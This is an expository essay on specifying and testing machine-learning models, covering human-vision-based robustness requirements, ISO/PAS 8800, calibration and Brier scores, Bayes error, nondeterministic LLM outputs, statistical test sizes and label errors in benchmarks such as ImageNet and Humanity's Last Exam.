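Abstention needs its own limit, because otherwise a model that never answered would have an error rate of zero. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 inputs within its domain and gets 6 wrong has an error rate of only 1% on its answers, but it leaves 40% of the inputs unanswered. Abstaining can also be dangerous. Hawkins notes that a car that stops for a nonexistent stop sign risks being hit from behind, and a car that stops because its detector abstained runs the same risk.

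### A specification based on human eyesight

A condition such as "heavy frost" still doesn't specify which images the model has to get right. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set this boundary by experiment, arguing that a vision model should recognise an object in an altered image if people still can.

They began with 50 ways of altering an image, taken from two existing software collections. Using a checklist of hazards in computer vision, they judged 45 of these relevant to safety, and 31 of the 45 could vary continuously from slight to severe. They tested eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise (random variation in the pixel values), and changes to the red, green and blue values.

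The settings of the software were no use as a scale, because brightening makes a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read. Hu and colleagues instead compared each altered image x′ with its original x and defined the visual change as

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the image,

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives, with 1 meaning all of it. A Δv near 1 therefore means that almost all of that information has been lost. One car picture had a Δv of 0.507 after its brightness was altered and 0.985 after it was badly blurred.

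About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The experiment on ImageNet photographs used 1,000 pairs of pictures for each alteration, and five people judged each picture. This produced 80,000 answers, half of them on unaltered pictures.

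Hu and colleagues sorted the altered pictures by Δv and used a statistical test to find where people's performance dropped significantly. They did this for accuracy, which gave a limit t_c, and for consistency (how often people gave an altered picture the same answer as its original), which gave a limit t_p. They call the range below each limit the "human-tolerated range".

| Alteration | t_c (accuracy) | t_p (consistency) |
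|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and their consistency held up to 0.91. These limits apply only to similar images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, both limits were 0.61.

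The limits go into two requirements. Let f be the model, f* the function that gives the correct label, and m the accuracy. P_X is the distribution of original images, and P_c is the distribution of altered images with Δv ≤ t_c. Correctness-preservation requires

m(f, f*, P_c) ≥ m(f, f*, P_X).

The model must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, provided the alterations stay within the range that humans tolerate. A tester needs correct labels to check this.

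Prediction-preservation needs no labels. Let d be 0 if the model gives an original and its altered version the same label, and 1 if it doesn't. The similarity s = 1 − E[d(f(x), f(x′))] is then the share of labels that survive the alteration (E stands for the average over pairs of images). The requirement is

s(f, P_p) ≥ s(f, P_ε),

where P_p contains pairs with Δv ≤ t_p, and P_ε contains only the least altered pairs. The least altered pairs serve as the baseline because comparing each original with itself would always give a similarity of 1, which may be unattainable.

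Both requirements are relative to the model's behavior on the originals. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels one of three originals and two of six altered versions. Its accuracy is a third in both cases, so it satisfies correctness-preservation despite being wrong most of the time. Testing against these requirements can show that frost makes a model worse, but somebody still has to set a limit on its errors in clear weather.

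### What the 13 models did

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence. But the statistical rule is strict. A model passes only if its average shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, Gaussian noise produced an average shortfall in accuracy of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The sum is about 0.0145, so ResNet50 failed, although its accuracy had dropped by less than half a percentage point. Even a model unaffected by noise would usually fail, because it would have to do clearly better on the noisy images than on the originals.

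On ImageNet, no shortfall exceeded 0.7 percentage points. The shortfalls on CIFAR-10 were much larger. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed by amounts that people tolerated.

More usefully, the requirements exposed weaknesses that an existing benchmark had missed. CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of altered images, uses five preset strengths for each alteration, so it has few images in some parts of the range that humans tolerate. Of seven models, RLAT had the highest accuracy on the benchmark's JPEG images but ranked fifth on correctness-preservation. A related model ranked second on both measures but last on prediction-preservation, keeping only 93.7% of its labels under compression when the requirement was 99.9%.

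These results are out of date, since all 13 models date from 2022 or earlier. The method treats a model as a black box, so it could be applied to a current one. However, it has only been worked out for recognising cars, and the tests assumed that every setting of an alteration was equally likely.

### Is human performance the right standard?

Human performance is a sensible minimum standard for jobs that people already do. Pedestrians rely on drivers to spot them through light frost, and it would be hard to defend replacing those drivers with a model that can't. But human performance has several weaknesses as a complete standard.

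How much frost the model must handle depends on how researchers test people. They show each image for only 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver approaching a junction can look for longer. With more time, people might tolerate more frost, and the limit for the model would rise.

It also says nothing about changes that defeat people. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison with 7,718 participants, 14 alterations and 16 categories of object. They plotted accuracy against Δv for people and for each model and measured the areas between the curves. If A_h is the area under the human curve and A_h>m is the area by which it lies above the model's curve, then

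human-relative robustness = 1 − A_h>m / A_h.

A value of 1 means that the model is never worse than people. A separate index measures how far the model is ahead of people, so a lead at one level of damage can't cancel a deficit at another. No model matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded about 0.85.

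Models have since improved. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on pictures with distortions unlikely to occur in the models' training data, such as mosaics made of other images. The people were tested in a laboratory and had 2.5 seconds to view each picture. The best models matched or beat the best people. This shows that a limit based on human eyesight can be too low, although it doesn't show that a car's detector outperforms a driver in fog, because such distortions don't occur on roads. A new version of a detector could stop detecting pedestrians in snow too thick for human eyes and still meet every requirement that Hu and colleagues wrote. If a better detector could prevent a collision that no human driver could avoid, the specification should require it.

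People are also a poor guide to which changes are hard for a model. Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of visual noise affected people in much the same way, whereas most models performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. Specifying only "noise" would be adequate for people but too coarse for these models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions, a severe change in brightness lowered nine models' accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild blur like frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people would have coped with the blur, but it is a good reason to test throughout the human-tolerated range, including the mild end, where a tester might expect no trouble.

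### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends the car industry's two older safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. It also applies where human eyesight is irrelevant, such as in an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. According to ISO, it covers risks from random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", which are roughly the inference errors caused by a model's own limits.

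The document doesn't require the model to be free of output insufficiencies. According to Hawkins, developers must refine the definition of the input space as they learn more about the model, and trace each refined safety requirement to a need of the vehicle or a possible cause of failure. If the model meets its requirements in only part of the input space, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that insufficiencies discovered during operation should also inform the requirements.

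The model chosen for Hawkins's stop-sign component keeps its required score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The vehicle's engineers can respond by keeping the car off the road in thicker fog or by giving it another source of information about signs. Either way, the model's D becomes smaller, but the reporting duty makes someone else responsible for handling the thicker fog. Hawkins also wants the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. A score of 0.90 doesn't show that unless someone also measures how well drivers do in the same haze.

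Critics of ISO/PAS 8800 mostly object to what it leaves to its users. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that it assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 states what developers must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. An operational design domain (ODD) can describe roads and weather, but listing everything a passenger might say is much harder.

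Some of this work is under way. ISO has marked the 2024 document for revision, but a proposal for a separate part on general requirements was abandoned in March 2026 (ISO stage 00.98). Work on two technical reports began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* is to cover worked applications, and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* is to cover the measurement that critics say is missing.

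## What counts as passing when outputs are probabilistic?

A tester who knows the operating conditions knows which inputs to try, but chance can still make it unclear whether a model has passed. A classifier may report that a photograph has an 80% chance of showing a dog, and testers need many outcomes to check such probabilities. A medical scan may be consistent with two diagnoses, which limits how well any model can choose between them. A chatbot may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, or change its answer after its developers retrain it, so testers need to ask the question repeatedly.

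### Checking a reported probability

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a fox "dog" with a probability of 0.8. The label is an inference error, but the probability may still be accurate, because about one in five answers given with that probability should be wrong. A single outcome can disprove only a probability of 0 or 1.

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns probability c, a fraction c are correct. If it assigns 0.8 to its answers on 100 independent inputs, about 80 should be correct, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Getting 77 correct would be unremarkable, but 70 is 2.5 standard deviations below the expected number. A calibrated model would get 70 or fewer correct only about 1% of the time, so this result is good evidence that the model is overconfident.

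Because models report many different probabilities, testers usually group answers into bins by reported probability, such as 0.7 to 0.8. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean reported probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by the number of answers. The result depends on how the tester draws the bins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that a model that always reports its own overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero, even though its probabilities don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

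The Brier score avoids both problems. If p is the reported probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is the average of (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose the true chance of being right is q. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that no other report has a better expected score than the true probability. The score also rewards informative probabilities. A model that reports 0.7 for everything and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. Another model, also right 70% of the time, reports 0.9 on half its inputs and 0.5 on the rest, and is right on 90% and 50% of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second model scores 0.17.

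ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-choice questions to 15 language models and asked for a probability with each answer. Someone who guessed at random and reported 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate at 82.7%, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored almost the same, 0.105, by reporting more suitable probabilities.

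A model's forecasts of its own success can be much less accurate on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed eight that already had solutions and five with defective wording. The model's probabilities for the other 87 implied about 54 successes, but it achieved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 0.5 every time.

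The chance of so few successes would be 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴ if the probabilities were well calibrated and the 87 outcomes were independent. That figure is too extreme because some of the problems were linked and were solved by the same argument. But even if the 87 problems carried only as much information as ten independent ones, a model with a true success rate of 62% would solve at most one of the ten only about 0.1% of the time, so the conclusion that the model was overconfident holds. The probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

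A requirement on a model's probabilities doesn't replace a requirement on the accuracy of its answers. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but a hospital may still find it too inaccurate to use.

### The lowest error rate any model could reach

Suppose a group of patients have identical scans, and 30% of them have a certain disease. A model that sees only the scans can't tell these patients apart. It is wrong for 30% of them if it always answers "no disease" and for 70% if it always answers "disease". More training data can't bring its error rate on these scans below 30%.

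For a yes-or-no task, let η(x) be the probability that the right answer is "yes" given the input x. The best possible answer is whichever is more probable, so the lowest achievable error rate, called the Bayes error, is

Err* = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}],

where E is the average over the operating conditions. If 80% of scans settle the diagnosis and the other 20% are like those above, the Bayes error is 0.2 × 30% = 6%. A requirement of 5% is then impossible to meet, and a model with an error rate of 7% has only one percentage point left to gain. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) recommends the measure for this reason, as a way to separate a model's deficiencies from the difficulty of its task. The limit depends on what the model receives. Adding a blood test to the input might lower it, so developers who can't meet a requirement may need better inputs instead of a better model.

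Ambiguous inputs also complicate the definition of an inference error, which assumes that each input x has a set of acceptable outputs A(x). When a healthy patient and a sick one have identical scans, neither "disease" nor "no disease" is right for both. The specification therefore has to define which answers are acceptable. If only the patient's actual diagnosis is acceptable, the permitted error rate has to be above the Bayes error. If the acceptable answer is whichever is more probable given the scan, and "no disease" is more probable, that answer is not an inference error even for the sick patient.

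The Bayes error is hard to estimate because nobody knows η(x). One method is to ask several people to label each input and use the share who answer "yes" to estimate η(x). Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that with one label per input, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is always zero. More labels reduce that bias, but people may hesitate for reasons that have little to do with the true uncertainty.

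Ushio and colleagues give the example of a model that has to sort small images into animals and everything else. Each image had around 50 human labels. The estimated lowest possible error rate was higher than the 0.05% that an existing model had already achieved. The people labelled shrunken images, whereas the original labels in effect described the images before shrinking, so the people's task was harder.

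Ushio and colleagues adjusted the shares to fit the original labels while keeping their order, which gave more plausible estimates. Calibration alone isn't enough to make an estimate accurate. If half of all inputs are "yes", giving every input a share of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but implies a Bayes error of 50%, even if every input has an obvious answer. If a model beats a published limit, the limit may therefore be wrong, or the model may have trained on the test data.

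### Why the same input can get different outputs

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable one, so the same input should always give the same output.

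Even when a model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different outputs, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how it splits up long sums. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

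Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed inference; in a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on this fix in SGLang, a program for running language models.

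Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, more than 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems were not identical across all the combinations, compared with only 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format. On a test of only 30 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format. The 32-bit format takes about twice the memory and time.

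Different wording is harmless if every version is acceptable, as with Feynman's birthplace, but the verdict can also change. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two runs of a coding model at temperature 0. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%.

Small differences between runs can grow more over long tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix real software problems. These agents are language models that use software tools over many steps. Two attempts at one problem were identical for 93 tokens, then one agent searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Across ten runs of the full 500-problem test, each setup's highest and lowest scores differed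 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove this variation, and it could make the results worse. One model solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

### How many runs does an input need?

When outputs vary, each one can still be right or wrong, but a single run is weak evidence of how reliably the model handles the input. An input that fails in 20% of runs has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing ten runs in a row. A tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. The 15 that always passed may still be unreliable, since an input that fails in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of passing all five.

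The specification has to define how much consistency is required. For a model with k attempts at each task, Bjarnason and colleagues use pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If c of m recorded runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of the m runs. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or about 22%, while pass@5 is 100%, because any five runs must include a success.

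The difference was large in their experiments. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% is relevant only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of automated tests may be able to, but a patient given five different diagnoses can't. For tasks without a test oracle, the average and all-five figures are better guides.

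Comparing two models also takes repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with typical variation, a tester needs about 9 runs of each model to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 to detect a difference of one. The same variation complicates tests that compare a model's outputs for two related inputs, because the outputs might differ even if the inputs were identical.

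### What retraining changes

Retraining with the same design and data still produces a different model. Training starts from random weights, or adds some to an existing model, and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of several tasks. When judging whether film reviews were positive, two versions gave the same answer to 98% of inputs on average. On COPA, a small set of questions about cause and effect, they agreed on only 68%.

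Changing the training data can have a similar effect while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, repeatedly trained small networks on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets. Two versions typically differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions. On one dataset, accuracy differed by 1.8 points and 16.1% of predictions changed. That dataset had only two classes, so whenever two versions disagreed, one of them was right. On average, only the more accurate version of a pair was right on about 9% of the molecules, and only the less accurate version was right on about 7%.

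A verdict on one version therefore doesn't carry over to the next. If a railway's pedestrian detector passes a test on a picture of a wheelchair user, developers need to repeat that test after retraining, even if the overall error rate has improved. Prastalo and Jablonka also found that averaging the predictions of five networks, each trained on a different resample, cut the disagreements by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample didn't reliably help. The networks were small and trained on at most a few thousand examples, so the percentages may not apply to large models.

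### From an error rate to a test

Suppose a specification requires an error rate below 1%. A tester draws n inputs independently from the operating conditions, and the model gets them all right. If the true error rate were 1%, each output would have a 0.99 chance of being right, and the chance of n right outputs in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. At any higher error rate it would be smaller still. To support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

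0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

The tester therefore needs 299 inputs with no errors. With 298, the chance is still just above 5%. The required number is roughly 3 divided by the permitted error rate, so a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 inputs and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

The 95% means that a model with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how common good models are.

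A good model can easily fail this test. One with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 inputs right. A tester can allow some errors by using more inputs: 473 for one error, or 628 for two. With two errors allowed, the same model's chance of passing rises to 39%. The tester has to choose the number of inputs and allowed errors in advance. Extending the test from 299 inputs to 473 after seeing one error gives a bad model a second chance to pass, so the 5% limit on its chance of passing no longer holds. If developers retrain the model to correct the error, they need new test inputs, because success on the old ones may only show that they fixed those cases.

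A failed test doesn't prove that the error rate is above the limit, so it helps to also report a range for the rate. Khaitan and colleagues report 9 successes in 87 attempts, a rate of 10.3% with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5%.

All of these numbers assume independent inputs. Running 30 inputs ten times each produces 300 outputs, but if each input always passes or always fails, those outputs contain no more information than 30 would. Thirty inputs without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 9.5%. Consecutive frames of a video or many recordings of one speaker cause the same problem. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of language models on computer tasks, accounts for this when estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, each with all its attempts, rather than individual attempts.

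A test result applies only to the conditions of the test, including the mix of day and night use. Moving the model to different processors or a different number format changes the system being tested.

Finally, the calculation assumes that every label is correct. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that all 299 are right is only 5%, so a perfect model would fail the test about 95% of the time. If the labels instead contain the same errors as the model's outputs, a model with an error rate well above 1% can pass.

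## How often are human labels wrong?

Several widely used datasets have wrong labels for well over 1% of their inputs. Several groups have relabelled ImageNet, where the original label is wrong for more than 10% of the validation images. Expert-written tests for language models have needed corrections to an even larger share of their questions, but many of those corrections were for unclear questions or faulty grading programs, not wrong answers.

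### How people make labels

Developers usually begin with a list of possible answers and instructions for choosing among them. Annotators then label the inputs, a rule such as a majority vote combines their answers, and reviewers may check some of the results. ImageNet's developers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They collected millions of images from the internet and crowdsourced the labels, as Liem and Panichella describe.

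Having several annotators per input protects well against slips, such as clicking on the wrong category. If each annotator gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%,

and a majority of five with probability 0.9%. The benefit disappears when annotators make the same mistake for the same reason. If none of them can tell a malamute from a husky, more votes won't help.

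Labelers' lack of expertise can affect a whole dataset. RVL-CDIP is a set of scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers. Its labels come from category tags that non-specialists later added to material indexed for litigation. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that seven annotators spent about two years reviewing the labels and found that 11.8% of the test pages had a wrong or doubtful label.

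Sometimes a mechanical rule produces the label, as in RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge which of two responses is better. Its developers insert errors into a good response and record the original as the better one. In some pairs, the original is deliberately short and the altered version is detailed, so a reader may reasonably prefer the altered version despite its errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) flagged 32% of the labels in one group of such pairs as probably wrong.

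Developers also copy errors from older datasets. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks, where they were sometimes repeated across many generated variants of one problem. Rerunning the procedure that produced the expected answers doesn't necessarily expose such mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces cases in which the same error occurred both when the expected answers were generated and when the procedure was rerun.

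### The case of ImageNet

In 2020 Liem and Panichella searched ImageNet for label problems by using models as a check on the human labels. They ran four well-known classifiers (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and ResNet101) on the 50,000 validation images. For 2,269 images (4.5%), none of the four models ranked the recorded label among its five most probable classes.

To sort these images, they calculated the entropy of each model's probabilities,

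H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Entropy is zero when a model gives one class all the probability and about 10 when it spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 classes. High entropy in all four models suggested that the picture had no clear object. One image with the label "kneepad" had lost its content when software cropped it to the size the networks require, so the models received a white patch. The annotator had seen the whole picture, and the label was right for that picture but useless for the cropped one.

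Low entropy and agreement among all four models on a different label suggested that another object was more prominent than the labelled one. For example, all four models predicted "baseball" with a probability of 1.0 for an image labelled "bucket". ImageNet allows only one label per image, so a model that predicts the other object is marked wrong.

Other problems came from the list of classes. Velvet is a material that appears in pictures of many things, and 18 of its 50 validation images were among the 2,269. Liem and Panichella also searched WordNet for related class names and found 11 pairs of synonyms, six pairs with the same or nearly the same spelling, and two pairs in which one thing is part of the other. The four models most often confused "laptop" and "notebook" (114 cases in total), followed by two swimwear classes that are both called "maillot" (102). More careful annotators couldn't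 have prevented these errors, because the list treats overlapping classes as separate.

The 4.5% figure is not the rate of label errors, because models also make mistakes on correctly labelled images, and a model that has learned a wrong label from the training data will reproduce it. To measure the label error rate, people had to re-examine the images.

Two projects have relabelled ImageNet. For ReaL, Beyer and colleagues (2020) asked raters to accept or reject classes that a set of models had proposed. For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators start afresh and draw a box around each noticeable object. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared both with the original labels and found that 11.1% were wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. In a further 30% of images, the original label is right but ReImageNet records several objects. The two projects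 agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the new labels also contain errors or doubtful judgements.

Guo then took the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Among the 1,833 with a definite verdict from ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object, the kind of hard example a tester would want. Building a harder test set from inputs that models get wrong therefore also collects label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

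This kind of search also misses many errors. The 61% amounts to about 1,100 images, while 11.1% of the validation set is more than 5,000. For roughly four out of five mislabelled images, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label.

Test sets other than ImageNet also contain label errors. Guo reports that Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets in 2021 and showed that label errors can change the ranking of models. Their method, confident learning, uses a model to flag inputs whose recorded label conflicts with its prediction, and people then check the flagged cases. Error rates vary widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Guo compared each label with the most common of about 50 human votes and found only 0.8% wrong.

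Confident learning works best when errors are scattered. On RVL-CDIP it estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, well below the 11.8% from the human review, and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The labellers made the same mistakes so consistently that the model learned them and gave the wrong labels high confidence.

### Wrong answers, unclear tasks and broken tests

A test for a language model can be wrong in more ways than an image label can. The expected answer may be wrong, the question may omit necessary information, the grading program may reject good answers, or the computer environment may lack a tool that the task requires. Only the first is strictly a label error, but any of them can make a correct model fail.

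Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the rest, and 1,143 questions (46%) were revised as a result. The remaining 689 (28%) are still uncertain, for example because the experts disagreed or lacked the necessary specialist knowledge.

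These numbers include revisions to the worked solution alone, which don't affect a model's score, so the share of wrong answers is below 73%. Most defects in the answer field were incorrect answers, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. For example, one question concerned a method for speeding up language models in which a "draft" model proposes tokens and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. If the same model is used as both, the expected acceptance rate is exactly 1. The answer key gave "less than 1" because its author had confused the method with the small rounding differences of real hardware.

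Land and Bikel searched for wrong labels without asking experts to read every question. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. They used 114 models as test takers and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The probability that a model's answer matches the recorded one is

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

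Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability passes difficulty, and a determines how steeply it rises. Very weak models match the recorded answer with probability c, and very strong ones with probability d. For a correct label, d should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better. A better fit at d = 0 means that more capable models match the recorded answer less often. A hard question with a correct label doesn't usually produce this pattern, though it can if strong models all give the same plausible wrong answer.

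The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyse. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a single best answer had a wrong label. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the reference verdicts came from GPT-5.4, a language model that weighed the judgements of other strong models. The percentages therefore partly measure agreement between models.

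The largest audit of 2026, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), covers all the kinds of fault. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Unclear or incomplete instructions accounted for about two thirds of the faults in mathematics and science, while grading problems accounted for more than half in both safety and information retrieval.

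People then checked 56 of the major faults, drawn from 12 benchmarks, and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part. Wang and colleagues also tested the agent against repairs that the maintainers of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently, and it found 14 of the 21 repaired problems. The agent therefore both raises false alarms and misses real faults, so the true share of faulty tasks could be above or below 25.7%.

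Faults can survive careful human review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 defects in the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, even though nine subject experts had taken part in several earlier rounds of review. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task have their own solution in mind and don't notice what the instructions leave out.

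The first and third examples below come from real benchmarks. The other two are illustrations that Wang and colleagues give.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The key gives "less than 1" where the answer is exactly 1 |
| Unclear task | The task is to "sort the records", but the test accepts only one order, which the instructions never mention |
| Faulty grading | The task asks for chemical structure codes, but the grading program looks for drug names |
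| Broken environment | The task is to inspect a project's history with the program git, which is not installed |

For an unclear task, the set of acceptable outputs A(x) is either undefined or larger than the set the grading program accepts. Somebody has to rewrite the question or widen the range of accepted answers, since correcting the answer key doesn't help. A broken environment needs a technical repair, and until somebody makes it, a failure there is no evidence about the model's answer.

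FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can each take a researcher hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a second version on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

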